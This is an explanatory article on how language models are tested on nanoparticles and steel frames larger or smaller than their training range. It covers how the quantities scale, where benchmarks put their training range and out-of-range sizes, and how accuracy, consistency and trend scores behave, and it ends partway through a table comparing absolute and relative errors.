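# Language models on physical structures larger or smaller than those in the training range: accuracy, consistency and physical reasoning

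## How physical quantities change with size

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. Chemists and engineers have begun to ask these models physical questions, such as how dense a small particle is or which level of a building bends most in an earthquake. One way to test how far the answers can be trusted is to change only the size of the object in the problem. A model may answer well about particles of the sizes in its training examples and badly about somewhat larger or smaller ones, although the same geometry applies to all of them.

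*Structural scale* here means the size of the object a problem describes, such as the radius of a particle or the number of stories in a frame. In writing about AI, "scale" more often means the size of the model, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Much of the evidence comes from tests of existing language models on nanoparticles and from models that researchers trained on steel frames. Nanoparticles and steel frames behave differently as they grow, and test scores are hard to interpret without knowing how. When the radius of a particle triples, some of its properties become 27 times larger and others stay the same.

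### From unit cell to nanoparticle

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in three directions. The entry *unit cell* in IUPAC's chemistry dictionary defines the unit cell as the smallest portion of material that forms the crystal when repeated regularly. The cell is a box, possibly slanted, and three edge lengths and three angles fix its shape.

Crystallographers store such descriptions in a text format, the Crystallographic Information File or CIF, which their international union developed in 1991, according to the Online Dictionary of Crystallography's *Crystallographic Information File* entry. People and programs can both read it. As CCDC's *Short Guide to CIFs* explains (CCDC is the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre), each item consists of a name that starts with an underscore and a value, and a "loop" holds tables such as the list of atom positions. A real CIF often carries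 details of the experiment as well. For an invented crystal with one atom in each cube of 4 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), the core of the file would look like this:

```
data_example
_cell_length_a     4.0
_cell_length_b     4.0
_cell_length_c     4.0
_cell_angle_alpha  90
_cell_angle_beta   90
_cell_angle_gamma  90
loop_
_atom_site_label
_atom_site_fract_x
_atom_site_fract_y
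_atom_site_fract_z
X1  0.0  0.0  0.0
```

The last line puts atom X1 at the corner of the cell, with its position given as fractions of the cell's edge lengths. These lines describe an endless crystal and don't specify the size of any particle cut from it, so anyone asking about a particle has to give its radius separately.

Making the particle on paper takes only arithmetic. Polat, Serpedin and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, a set of test problems for language models, copy the cell 20 times along each of its edges, choose a centre $x_0$, and keep every atom that lies within a distance R of it:

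$$C_R = \{\, x_i : \lVert x_i - x_0 \rVert \le R \,\}$$

They call this carving. For the 4 Å crystal, the block would be 80 Å wide and contain 8,000 atoms, which leaves room for the largest sphere they carve, 60 Å across. But the shortest cell edge in their collection is 2.884 Å, and 20 copies of that span only 57.7 Å, slightly less than the 60 Å needed. *How Far Can You Grow?* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method on ten well-known crystals to test programs that generate atomic structures, but makes 60 copies, which is ample.

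The atoms keep their crystal positions after the cut. In a real nanoparticle, the surface atoms have lost their neighbours on one side and tend to shift, other molecules attach to the surface, and heat makes all the atoms vibrate. *C2NP*, a related benchmark (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), lists these effects, along with crystal defects, among the things that carving leaves out. This simplification gives an exact answer at every radius from geometry alone, but a perfect score would show only that the model can handle ideal balls of crystal, not how well it does on particles from a laboratory.

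### What grows and what stays the same

The number of atoms in a carved particle is roughly the volume of the sphere divided by the volume that belongs to each atom. In the invented crystal each atom has a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 Å³ to itself, so

$$N \approx \frac{\tfrac{4}{3}\pi R^3}{64\ \text{Å}^3}$$

This gives about 65 atoms at R = 10 Å and about 1,770 at R = 30 Å. Tripling the radius multiplies the number of atoms, the volume and the mass by 3³ = 27. The distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour remains 4 Å, because carving removes atoms without moving those that remain. The bulk density (the density of the infinite crystal) also stays the same, because mass and volume grow together.

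| Invented 4 Å crystal | R = 10 Å | R = 30 Å | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere volume (Å³) | 4,189 | 113,097 | 27 |
| Atoms, estimated from volume | 65 | 1,767 | 27 |
| Atoms, exact count around a central atom | 81 | 1,791 | 22 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (Å) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Bulk density (atoms per Å³) | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 1 |

The cube law estimates the number of atoms well for large particles but only roughly for small ones, because atoms sit in shells around the centre and each shell falls entirely inside or outside the sphere. *A117609*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists how many points of a cubic grid lie in a ball. For this crystal it gives 81 atoms at 10 Å, a quarter more than the estimate. At 30 Å the companion table, OEIS's *A210641*, leads to 1,791 atoms, just over 1% more than the estimate.

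The number of atoms in a sphere cut from a real crystal also grows roughly as the cube of the radius. In *How Far Can You Grow?*, Polat and colleagues count 55 silver atoms at a radius of 6 Å and 6,603 at 30 Å, a factor of 120 where the cube law gives 125. Silver and gold have the same arrangement of atoms at almost the same spacing, and their counts are identical at 13 Å and 17 Å. At 15 Å, silver has 791 atoms and gold has 887, because one shell of 96 atoms lies just outside the sphere in silver and just inside it in gold.

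For the larger collection in *SCALAR*, Polat and colleagues report a mean of 377 atoms at 10 Å and 10,152 at 30 Å, about 27 times as many, as a cube law predicts when the radius triples. They describe the growth as approximately linear in the radius, citing a correlation of 0.967 and a slope of about 478 atoms per ångström. But an exact cube law through their mean at 30 Å, sampled at the even radii they list from 10 to 30 Å, gives the same correlation and slope, because a cubic curve looks fairly straight over a threefold range. The difference matters at 20 Å, where a straight line between the two means gives about 5,260 atoms and the cube law gives about 3,010.

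The same percentage error in a predicted volume produces very different absolute errors at different sizes. For a sphere, a 10% overestimate is too high by 419 Å³ at a radius of 10 Å and by 11,310 Å³ at 30 Å.

### Why small particles look denser

Bulk density does not change with size, but the density of a finite particle depends on which volume one divides by, because the particle has no obvious boundary. A common choice is the volume of the *convex hull*, the shape of a tight wrapping stretched around the centres of the outermost atoms. The hull lies inside the sphere of radius R because atoms rarely sit exactly on the sphere and the hull's flat faces cut across the sphere's curved surface.

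The gap between hull and sphere is thin at any size, but it takes up a larger share of a small particle's volume. Polat and colleagues report in *SCALAR* a mean hull volume of 107,352 Å³ at 30 Å, which is 95% of the sphere's 113,097 Å³. At 10 Å the printed figure is 3.251 Å³, which must be a misprint for 3,251, since the same paper gives 1,103 Å³ as the smallest hull volume in the whole collection. With that correction, the hull fills 78% of the small sphere's 4,189 Å³. A ball with the same volume as the hull would have a radius of 9.2 Å for the small particle and 29.5 Å for the large one, so the gap is less than an ångström thick in both.

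All the atoms still count towards the mass, so a smaller volume means a higher density. If the particle has as much mass as its sphere would at bulk density, the hull-based density is about 29% above the bulk value at 10 Å and about 5% above it at 30 Å. The effect is larger in the invented crystal because its atoms are so far apart. The hull around its 81 atoms at 10 Å encloses 2,901 Å³, or 36 Å³ per atom instead of 64. The hull passes through the centres of the outer atoms, so the calculation includes the full mass of each one but only part of the cube of space that belongs to it.

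In *C2NP*, Polat and colleagues find the same pattern as the radius increases from 6 to 30 Å. Hull-based density falls smoothly and then levels off, while the shortest distance between atoms stays effectively constant. They also point to the underlying rule that a sphere's surface-to-volume ratio is 3/R, which makes it three times as high at 10 Å as at 30 Å.

This effect conflicts with the cube law in a way that can make test results misleading. Suppose a model quotes the bulk density for every particle, while the examiner computes density from the hull. The model's answer will be about 22% too low at 10 Å but only 5% too low at 30 Å, so the model will seem to improve with size even though it ignores size.

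### Steel frames and story drift

The second kind of structure is a two-dimensional building frame made of vertical columns and horizontal beams. A *story* is one level of the frame, and a *bay* is the space between two neighbouring columns. Wind or an earthquake pushes every floor sideways a little. The upper floors usually shift the most because each floor's movement adds to that of the floors below. The building's safety depends more on how far each story's ceiling shifts relative to its floor than on how far each floor shifts in total.

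Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OraclePhys*, who train language models on such frames, express this as the inter-story drift ratio, or *story drift* for short:

$$\delta_k = \frac{u_k - u_{k-1}}{h_k}$$

Here $u_k$ is the sideways displacement of floor k, $u_0$ is zero because the base does not move, and $h_k$ is the height of story k. If the second floor has moved 0.60 inches and the third 1.07 inches, and the story between them is 13 feet (156 inches) high, its drift is 0.47/156, or 0.003. The *governing story* is the one with the largest drift.

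Which story governs, meaning which has the largest drift, depends on the force each story carries and how stiff it is. Each story carries the sideways load of every floor above it, so the lowest story carries the total load. Thick columns, rigid joints and diagonal braces make a story stiffer, and damage makes it weaker. One problem in *OraclePhys* requires weighing force against stiffness, because no single line of the description determines the answer. The frame has five stories and three bays. Stories 1, 2 and 4 have braces in all three bays, story 3 has braces in two bays and much lighter columns than the rest, and story 5 has no braces. The load increases with height. If it increased in proportion to height, story 5 would carry a third of the total force and story 3 would carry four fifths. Story 5 still governs, and the full order from largest drift to smallest is 5, 3, 2, 4, 1. Li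 and colleagues note that story 3 comes close to overtaking story 5.

A finite-element program computes the correct answers by dividing the frame into simple pieces and solving the equilibrium equations for all of them together.

A taller frame has more stories to compare and therefore more possible answers. This differs from the effect of size on particles, because drift is a ratio and no cube law links it to the number of stories. Three stories can be ranked by drift in 6 different orders, and six stories in 720. A random guess at the governing story will be right one time in three on a three-story frame and one time in six on a six-story frame, so some loss of accuracy on taller frames would appear even with random guessing.

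### How a language model receives the problem

The models in these tests receive only text, called the *prompt*. For the frame just described, the prompt is a short list of the bays and stories, the total load, the steel section of the columns in each story, the type of joint and the position of the braces. The model must then rank all five stories in JSON, a format that a grading program can read. *LLM4Mat-Bench*, a collection of tests on the properties of crystals, presents the crystals as a chemical composition alone, a CIF or a prose description.

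A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the question, while a *few-shot* prompt places solved examples before it. *SCALAR* uses one or three examples, and *OraclePhys* uses as many as 32. Examples show the expected form of the answer, but they can also reveal part of the physics. If an example gives the atom count of the invented crystal at 10 Å, a model that applies the cube law could multiply it by 27 to find the count at 30 Å, without working out the volume of a cell.

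*Chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. For the same particle, the model might calculate the sphere's volume, divide it by 64 Å³ and get 1,767 atoms. The examiner can ask for these steps in the prompt, and some models write them by default.

Unlike these methods, *fine-tuning* changes the model's parameters, by continuing its training on examples of one task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on 3,760 frames with their solutions. They trained separate copies of the model on the same frames with different kinds of solution. One copy learned from full rankings of the stories, another from the largest drift alone, and another only from whether the frame stayed within a permitted drift.

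## What counts as outside the training range

Li and colleagues generated all the frames they used to fine-tune their copies of Qwen3-8B. The tallest has four stories, so a six-story frame is clearly outside the training range. Polat and colleagues used the questions in *SCALAR* to test language models that other organisations had already trained on vast collections of text. They also label some particle sizes as outside the training range, but that range is much less clear.

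### Shift, interpolation and extrapolation

Suppose x is a question, such as a request for the density of a particular particle, and y is the correct answer. The training examples have a distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each pair of question and answer, and the test examples have one too. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the two. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on how well language-processing programs cope with new data. They sort shifts by splitting the distribution into two factors:

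$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor p(x) describes how often each question comes up, and p(y | x) describes which answer is right. In a *covariate shift*, only p(x) changes. Testing a model on 30 Å particles after training it on particles of up to 28 Å is a covariate shift, because the same rule answers the new questions. In a *label shift*, the right answers to the same questions change. That would happen if the training examples computed density from the convex hull, but the test computed it from the sphere and nobody told the model.

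In tests of size, a case is *in-distribution* (ID) if its size is within the training range and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is smaller or larger. *Interpolation* is predicting at a size between those in the training examples, and *extrapolation* is predicting at a size below the smallest or above the largest.

These terms are harder to apply when examples differ in many ways at once. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) and *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) both use the convex hull of the training examples, rather than of atoms, and count a prediction as interpolation only if the new example falls inside it. The 2021 paper argues that this almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions, so nearly every prediction would be an extrapolation, even for ordinary examples.

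*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes the conclusion. In the last internal layer of typical networks, most test examples fall inside the hull. More importantly for size tests, accuracy is better predicted by how close a test example is to the training examples than by whether it falls inside the hull. Distance from the training examples may therefore matter more than being inside or outside the hull, even when only one quantity varies.

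### Why researchers vary size

When the shift is in size, the distance outside the training range can be measured. A 30 Å particle, for example, is 2 Å beyond a limit of 28 Å. Many of the shifts that Hupkes and colleagues catalogue have no obvious unit. A program trained on government documents might do badly on telephone calls, but nobody can say how far apart the two are, and the review notes that "domain" has no precise definition.

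The examiner also chooses both the examples and the rule that divides them into training and test sets. Hupkes and colleagues call such tests "fully generated" and say this control often makes them the most precise kind. Only 11% of the studies they reviewed used them. For a carved particle or a simplified steel frame, a program can compute the true answer at any size, including sizes that nobody has built or measured.

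Covariate shift alone is a rather weak condition, though. It requires each question to keep the same answer, but it would still hold if the answers followed one formula up to 28 Å and a different one above. Examples below 28 Å could not reveal the second formula, so a model could not be faulted for missing it. Carved nanoparticles avoid this problem because the same distance test selects their atoms at every radius. Real nanoparticles have shifted surface atoms, so they may not follow one rule at every size, which makes the ideal ones a fairer test of extrapolation.

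### How far the tests go

*SCALAR*, *C2NP* and RADII each divide similar particles differently. *How Far Can You Grow?*, by Polat and colleagues, introduces the RADII benchmark. The table lists all three alongside *OraclePhys*. The atom percentages come from the cube law.

| Benchmark | Training range | ID test sizes | OOD test sizes | Furthest below range | Furthest above range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
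| *SCALAR* | 12–28 Å | 13, 15, 17, 20, 24, 27 Å | 10, 11, 29, 30 Å | 17% in radius, 42% in atoms | 7% in radius, 23% in atoms |
| *C2NP* | 8–28 Å | 10, 11, 17, 21, 24, 26 Å | 6, 7, 29, 30 Å | 25% in radius, 58% in atoms | 7% in radius, 23% in atoms |
| RADII | 8–28 Å | 11, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21 Å | 6, 7, 29, 30 Å | 25% in radius, 58% in atoms | 7% in radius, 23% in atoms |
| *OraclePhys* | 3–4 stories | none | 5–6 stories | none | 50% in stories |

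The upward steps in size are small. A radius of 30 Å is 1.07 times 28 Å, which makes the volume 1.23 times as large. The atom counts in RADII closely match this ratio, with 9,148 atoms in the largest training particle and 11,298, or 24% more, in the largest test particle. Someone who read only that a model "fails to extrapolate to larger particles" would probably imagine a bigger jump.

The steps below the training range are larger than the steps above it in percentage terms, but smaller in number of atoms. In RADII, the smallest test particle has 33 atoms, 59% fewer than the 81 in the smallest training particle. *SCALAR* reports a mean of 10,152 atoms at 30 Å. Scaled from that figure, the step up from 28 to 30 Å adds about 1,900 atoms, whereas the step down from 12 to 10 Å removes fewer than 300.

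Some OOD radii are also about as close to the training radii as the ID radii are. Radii in *SCALAR* increase in steps of 1 Å, and every ID radius has training radii 1 Å below and 1 Å above it. The OOD radii 11 and 29 Å are also 1 Å from the nearest training radius, but have a neighbour on only one side. If closeness to the training data is what matters, as Bonnasse-Gahot found for other networks, a 29 Å particle is hardly more out of distribution than a 27 Å one.

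Whether a size counts as outside the training range depends on the benchmark. A 10 Å particle is a training example in RADII, an in-distribution (ID) test case in C2NP and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test case in SCALAR, although the three benchmarks come from the same research group.

*OraclePhys* tests frames further outside the training range. Its training frames have two or three bays and its test frames have three or four, so the frames grow in width as well as height. The largest training frame has 4 × 3 = 12 panels (one panel is one bay of one story), while the test frames have between 15 and 24. Li and colleagues use the terms of Hupkes and colleagues to classify this as a covariate shift in size. The label fits because the same finite-element program supplies all the answers.

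A taller frame also lengthens the description that a language model reads and the ranking it has to write. "Story 5" is often the right answer in the test but never in training. In a question about a particle, by contrast, going from 28 to 30 Å changes only one number in the prompt. A model could therefore make mistakes on taller frames because it has never written a list of six, regardless of what it has learned about drift.

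The frame test also lacks an in-distribution comparison, because every held-out frame is taller than every training frame. Li and colleagues use it to find which training method works best on taller frames, which it can show, but it can't measure how much the added height reduces accuracy.

### Models that never trained on the split

*C2NP*, *RADII* and *OraclePhys* train models on the sizes set aside for training. *SCALAR* also sets aside training radii and trains some graph networks (programs that treat atoms as linked points) for comparison, but it only prompts the language models, which are its main subject. These models were already trained, and they had not seen the particles between 12 and 28 Å unless the same data happened to be in their training text.

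In a zero-shot prompt, "OOD" is the benchmark's label for four radii, and the model's training data may include structures of those sizes. The comparison can still show whether answers are worse at some sizes than at others, but it can't show that the 28 Å boundary caused the difference, because the models never encountered that boundary.

If each radius counts equally, the spheres on the OOD list also have 55% more volume on average than those on the ID list, so the same percentage error in volume produces a larger average absolute error on the OOD list.

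*Pretraining* is a model's first, general training on large amounts of text. When researchers test a pretrained model directly, they often take for granted that the test data differ from the pretraining data. Hupkes and colleagues call this an *assumed shift*. In their review, they report that its share of the literature had been rising, mainly because training datasets are enormous and often private. They consider this trend a move in the wrong direction.

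One can reasonably suspect that a size is rare in the pretraining text without having a complete list of that text. For example, presumably few documents give the hull volume of a ball of 10,000 atoms. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers sometimes assume a distribution shift because general knowledge makes it plausible.

But the reply supports a gradual decline in familiarity more than it supports these particular lists. For the labels in *SCALAR* to match the pretraining data, particles with radii of 10, 11, 29 and 30 Å would have to be rarer there than particles with radii of 13 or 27 Å. The opposite could easily be true, since 10 and 30 Å are 1 and 3 nanometres, and authors might well prefer round figures. Questions of this kind may also be so unusual that every radius is about equally unfamiliar. Counting how often each radius appears would settle the matter for models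 whose makers release their training text. The reply would be much stronger for a test at ten times the radius.

Few-shot prompts could restore a real range, because the examples in them have known sizes, though a single example gives only a point of reference. Polat and colleagues do not state in the paper which radii their examples come from, and they refer readers to a code repository for the experimental details. With examples at 14, 18 and 22 Å, the prompt would cover only 14 to 22 Å, and questions about 24 and 27 Å would require extrapolation from the prompt even though they are labelled ID. An example at 30 Å would show the model a size that is meant to be outside the range.

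*Stress-Testing Multimodal Foundation Models for Crystallographic Reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, handles this more clearly. It uses ten crystals, each carved at radii of 7, 8, 9 and 10 Å. It holds out one radius at a time and includes 15 examples of the same crystal in the prompt, with five orientations at each of the other three radii. Holding out 8 or 9 Å tests interpolation and holding out 7 or 10 Å tests extrapolation, at least relative to the prompt.

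Averaged over the ten crystals, the published errors in the number of atoms are 26% at 7 Å, 16% at 8 Å, and 11% at both 9 and 10 Å. By this measure, the error rises when extrapolating downwards but not upwards. Converted into atoms, the same errors are about 25, 22, 24 and 32, which makes the upward step look harder. The test question also supplied the coordinates of the atoms, so a model could in principle have counted them and ignored the examples. Even with a real range, these numbers are weak evidence about extrapolation.

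### Changes other than size

Rotating a particle changes the coordinates of almost all its atoms but not its density, volume or nearest-neighbour distance. Unfamiliar orientations are a covariate shift by the formal definition, but they are not a change of size. The particle benchmarks hold some orientations back for testing, and Polat and colleagues acknowledge in *SCALAR* that the orientation splits mainly test whether a model can parse the text reliably. Size and orientation also change together in *SCALAR*. The OOD cases have new radii and sample orientations at spacings of 16° and 28°, while the ID cases use 18°, so a gap between the groups may not be due to radius alone.

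A radius is one of the constants in a problem, so testing a model on different sizes is a special case of changing a problem's numbers while keeping its physics the same. In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built 100 physics problems whose constants a program can change, with three variants of each in the first release. An answer must be within 1% of the true value to count as correct. Across 15 models, average accuracy fell by 22.5 percentage points, from about 69% on the original problems to 47% on the altered ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

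The scoring rule weakens that conclusion. A model gets credit for an altered problem only if it solves all the variants, while the original needs one correct answer. A model that could never solve 15% of the problems and made a careless mistake in 18% of its attempts at the rest would score about 70% on the originals and 47% on sets of three variants. Those scores are close to the reported averages, and they require no memorisation. Accuracy on each variant separately would distinguish memorisation from careless mistakes. *ABench-Physics* also defines no range for its constants, so a new value may be larger, smaller or more ordinary than the old one. It tests whether a model can solve the same problem with different numbers, and a model could do that perfectly well but still fail at extreme sizes.

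A test can also keep the size of a structure and change its arrangement, for instance by moving the supports of a beam or the braces of a frame. Whether the new structure falls outside the training range depends on what varied among the training examples. The frames in *OraclePhys* already differ in their braces and damage, so a four-story frame with a new pattern of braces is still fairly similar to them.

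The 2025 crystal benchmark also has a test that keeps the radius fixed and uses an entirely new material. Polat and colleagues report that errors in this test are thousands of times larger than with a held-out radius. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which errors in cell lengths are often above 15% for new materials and mostly under 15% for new radii.

Leakage can undo any of these splits, because a test case that the model has already seen with its answer no longer tests extrapolation, whatever its size. RADII reduces this risk by keeping every test radius out of the training set and by separating test orientations from training orientations by at least 8°, so that the training set doesn't contain slightly rotated copies of test particles. These precautions work for models that learn only from the benchmark's own training set, but they can't remove anything from a language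 model's pretraining text. If a benchmark's files are public, they may end up in the pretraining text of later models. Li and colleagues can generate new frames to address this, and a particle benchmark could use crystals carved at unpublished radii.

A language model has very probably already encountered the formula for the volume of a sphere, which still holds above the training range's upper limit of 28 Å. Applying the formula correctly at 30 Å is legitimate, but it is little evidence that the model could have worked out the rule from smaller particles.

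## Measuring accuracy, consistency and physical reasoning separately

In *SCALAR*, Polat and colleagues score each language model separately on accuracy, consistency, breaches of physical limits and "reasoning", by which they mean predicting how a property changes with size. They do this because an average error may not distinguish between models that fail in different ways. For example, one model might know the formula for a sphere's volume but misread the radius, while another might ignore the radius and give the same wrong volume every time.

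Three hypothetical models show what each kind of score can detect. An examiner asks each model for the volume of a spherical particle at radii of 10, 20 and 30 Å, asking each question five times. To keep the arithmetic simple, the true answer is the volume of the sphere rather than of the convex hull. The low model always answers 20% below the true value. The constant model gives the volume of a sphere of radius 20 Å, whatever radius the examiner asks about. The noisy model's five answers at each radius are 60%, 80%, 100%, 120% and 140% of the true value, in random order, so their average equals the true value.

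| Volume in Å³ | R = 10 Å | R = 20 Å | R = 30 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 4,189 | 33,510 | 113,097 |
| Low model | 3,351 | 26,808 | 90,478 |
| Constant model | 33,510 | 33,510 | 33,510 |
| Noisy model | 2,513 to 5,864 | 20,106 to 46,914 | 67,858 to 158,336 |

### Accuracy

Let $y_i$ be the true value in question i, $\hat y_i$ the model's answer, and n the number of answers. The *mean absolute error* is

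$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat y_i - y_i|$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) has the same units as the quantity being predicted. An error of 100 Å³ counts the same for a tiny particle as for a huge one. The low model has an MAE of 10,053 Å³, and the constant model has an MAE of 36,303 Å³.

The *mean relative error* divides each error by the true value before averaging:

$$\text{MRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\hat y_i - y_i|}{y_i}$$

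Forecasters multiply the mean absolute relative error by 100 and call it the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that percentage errors only make sense for quantities with a meaningful zero. Volume, density and story drift have one, but temperature in degrees Celsius doesn't.

Relative error also requires a true value other than zero. *Foundation or Formula* (2026), a comparison of forecasting methods on eight kinds of simulated data, left one kind out of its percentage results because every series of that kind contained a zero. In tests of size, zeros occur when the examiner scores changes instead of values. For example, the true change in a carved particle's nearest-neighbour distance is zero, so its relative error is undefined.

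A *log error* compares the answer with the true value as a ratio:

$$E_{\log} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat y_i}{y_i}\right|$$

An answer ten times too high and an answer ten times too low both have a log error of 1. *Application Performance Modeling via Tensor Completion* (2022) prefers measures of this kind because they treat overestimates and underestimates by the same factor alike. Relative error, by contrast, is 100% for an answer twice the true value and 50% for an answer half the true value. The low model's log error of 0.097 corresponds to a typical error by a factor of 1.25, and the constant model's 0.477 corresponds to a factor of 3.

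In *SCALAR*, Polat and colleagues instead compute a measure x, such as the MAE, and then report $\log_{10}(x+1)$, with a ceiling for values of x above 100,000. For the MAE, this is the logarithm of an average error, so the largest particles still dominate it, whereas $E_{\log}$ gives every particle the same weight. On the *SCALAR* scale, the low model would score 4.00 and the constant model 4.56, although the constant model's MAE is 3.6 times as large. The formula also converts measures that run from 0 to 1 into scores between 0 and 0.301, so a perfect correlation of 1 appears as 0.301.

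The accuracy measure in *SCALAR* also combines density, volume and nearest-neighbour distance. If it averages them without rescaling, volume errors dominate the result, because a 20% error can be 22,619 Å³ in volume but only 1 g/cm³ in density.

### Consistency

The simplest kind of consistency is a small spread over repeats of one question. For N answers with an average of $\bar y$, the standard deviation is

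$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(\hat y_k - \bar y)^2}$$

Polat and colleagues ask each question five times, calculate the standard deviation s of the answers, and average s over all questions. Like absolute error, s has the same units as the quantity and grows with it. For the noisy model, s rises from 1,185 Å³ at a radius of 10 Å to 31,989 Å³ at 30 Å, although the model is no less consistent. Dividing s by the mean answer $\bar y$ gives a *relative spread* of 28% at every radius.

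*SCALAR* calls its score "cross-scale consistency", but it measures this by repeating a question at one radius, which can't show whether answers at different radii are consistent with each other. A model that gave the same answer to every question would get a perfect score.

Agreement across rewordings needs a different measure. If the examiner asks one question in W wordings, the share of pairs of answers that agree is

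$$A = \frac{2}{W(W-1)}\sum_{v<w} a_{vw}$$

where $a_{vw}$ is 1 if the answers to wordings v and w lie within, say, 5% of each other, and 0 otherwise. For the smallest particle, the prompts could give a radius of 10 Å, a radius of 1 nanometre, or a diameter of 20 Å. A model that mistook the diameter for the radius would answer eight times too high in the last case, and only one pair in three would agree.

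Suppose wording doesn't affect any of the three imagined models. The low and constant models then score 100%, but the noisy model averages only 20%, because two of its answers match only when both are the same percentage of the true value. To separate sensitivity to wording from ordinary noise, the examiner has to repeat each wording several times and compare the averages.

Answers at different sizes can also contradict each other. For a sphere's volume, the departure from the cube law between two radii is

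$$D = \left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat V(R_2)}{\hat V(R_1)} - 3\log_{10}\frac{R_2}{R_1}\right|$$

The low model has D = 0 for every pair of radii, because the missing 20% cancels in the ratio. For radii of 10 and 30 Å, the constant model gives a ratio of 1, while the law gives 27, so D = 1.43.

This measure doesn't use the true volumes, so an examiner could apply it to particles that nobody has measured. But the law has to match the quantity. The corrected mean hull volumes in *SCALAR* grow about 33-fold between 10 and 30 Å, not 27-fold as the sphere law predicts. A model that predicted the hull volumes perfectly would therefore have D = 0.087 under that law, which is nearly as large as the low model's log error.

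### Physical limits, trends and choices

The *constraint violation rate* is the share of readable answers that break a physical limit. A particle's volume must be positive and can't exceed $(2R)^3$, the volume of the cube that just encloses the sphere. At R = 10 Å that cube holds 8,000 Å³, so the constant model's answer of 33,510 Å³ is impossible. Its other answers are within the limits, as are all answers from the low and noisy models. A tighter upper limit would catch more errors, but a limit equal to the sphere's own volume would count every overestimate as a violation.

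Polat and colleagues define hallucination as a combination of broken limits and self-contradiction over repeated questions. They acknowledge that this measure overlaps with their consistency score and that the overlap may amplify failures of the same kind. They also note that leaving out parse failures may bias the results. A model that produces unreadable output mainly on hard questions would look better than it is.

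To measure trend reasoning, the examiner can rank the true changes between sizes, rank the predicted changes, and compare the two orders. With m changes and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of change j. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The true volume rises by 29,322 Å³ from 10 to 20 Å, by 79,587 Å³ from 20 to 30 Å, and by 108,909 Å³ over the whole range. The low model puts these changes in the right order. So does the noisy model in 113 of the 125 possible combinations of one answer per radius, and its average ρ is 0.95. The constant model predicts no change at all, so there is nothing to rank and ρ is undefined.

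Rank correlation is lenient because it measures only order. A model that treated volume as growing with the *square* of the radius would also score 1, even though it would predict a 9-fold increase from 10 to 30 Å instead of a 27-fold one. Similarly, for the five-story frame whose true order of drift is 5, 3, 2, 4, 1, the answer 3, 5, 2, 4, 1 has a rank correlation of 0.9 but gets the governing story wrong.

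Polat and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the mean absolute error of the predicted changes. This catches some wrong growth laws, but it also makes the reasoning score depend on accuracy again. The low model's predicted changes are in the right order and proportions but too small by 14,521 Å³ on average, so the penalty would lower its reasoning score for an error unrelated to trend.

*SCALAR* also has a reverse task, in which the model receives a particle's properties and must choose the crystal it came from among three or five candidates. If $p^*$ lists the target's properties and $p_j$ those of candidate j, the distance and the regret are

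$$d_j = \frac{\lVert p^* - p_j\rVert}{\lVert p^*\rVert}, \qquad \text{regret} = d_{\text{chosen}} - \min_j d_j$$

Regret separates near misses from choices that are far off, which a count of correct choices can't do. But if the right crystal is among the candidates and matches the target exactly, the smallest distance is zero and regret equals distance. The regret and distance columns are identical in every row of the published results, so they amount to one measure. Volume also dominates the formula as printed. For a particle with a density of 5 g/cm³ and a volume of 30,000 Å³, a candidate with twice the density and the same volume would be less than 0.0002 away.

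Suppose the examiner gives each imagined model one of the three true volumes, and the model chooses the radius for which its own volume estimate is closest. The low and noisy models always choose correctly because the three volumes are so far apart. The constant model has to guess, and its average regret is 4.21.

| Measure | Perfect score | Low model | Constant model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
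| Mean absolute error (Å³) | 0 | 10,053 | 36,303 | 12,064 |
| Mean relative error | 0% | 20% | 257% | 24% |
| Mean relative error after averaging five answers | 0% | 20% | 257% | 0% |
| Mean log error | 0 | 0.097 | 0.477 | 0.109 |
| Relative spread over repeats | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Agreement across rewordings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Departure from cube law, mean of three pairs | 0 | 0 | 0.954 | 0.146 |
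| Constraint violations | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Rank correlation of changes | 1 | 1 | undefined | 0.95 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 4.21 | 0 |

The low and noisy models are almost equally accurate on all three measures of single answers, but their errors need different corrections. Multiplying the low model's answers by 1.25 would make every one exactly right. A user could remove the noisy model's error without a correction factor, by asking several times and averaging the answers. No correction factor or averaging would help the constant model, even though it is perfectly consistent over repeats and rewordings.

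### The opposite biases of absolute and relative error

The low model is equally good at every size, yet its absolute error grows 27-fold between 10 and 30 Å.

| Error | R = 10 Å | R = 20 Å | R = 30 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low model, absolute (Å³) | 838 | 6,702 | 22,619 |
| Low model, relative | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Constant model, absolute (Å³) | 29,322 | 0 | 79,587 |
| Constant model, relative | 700% | 0% | 70% |

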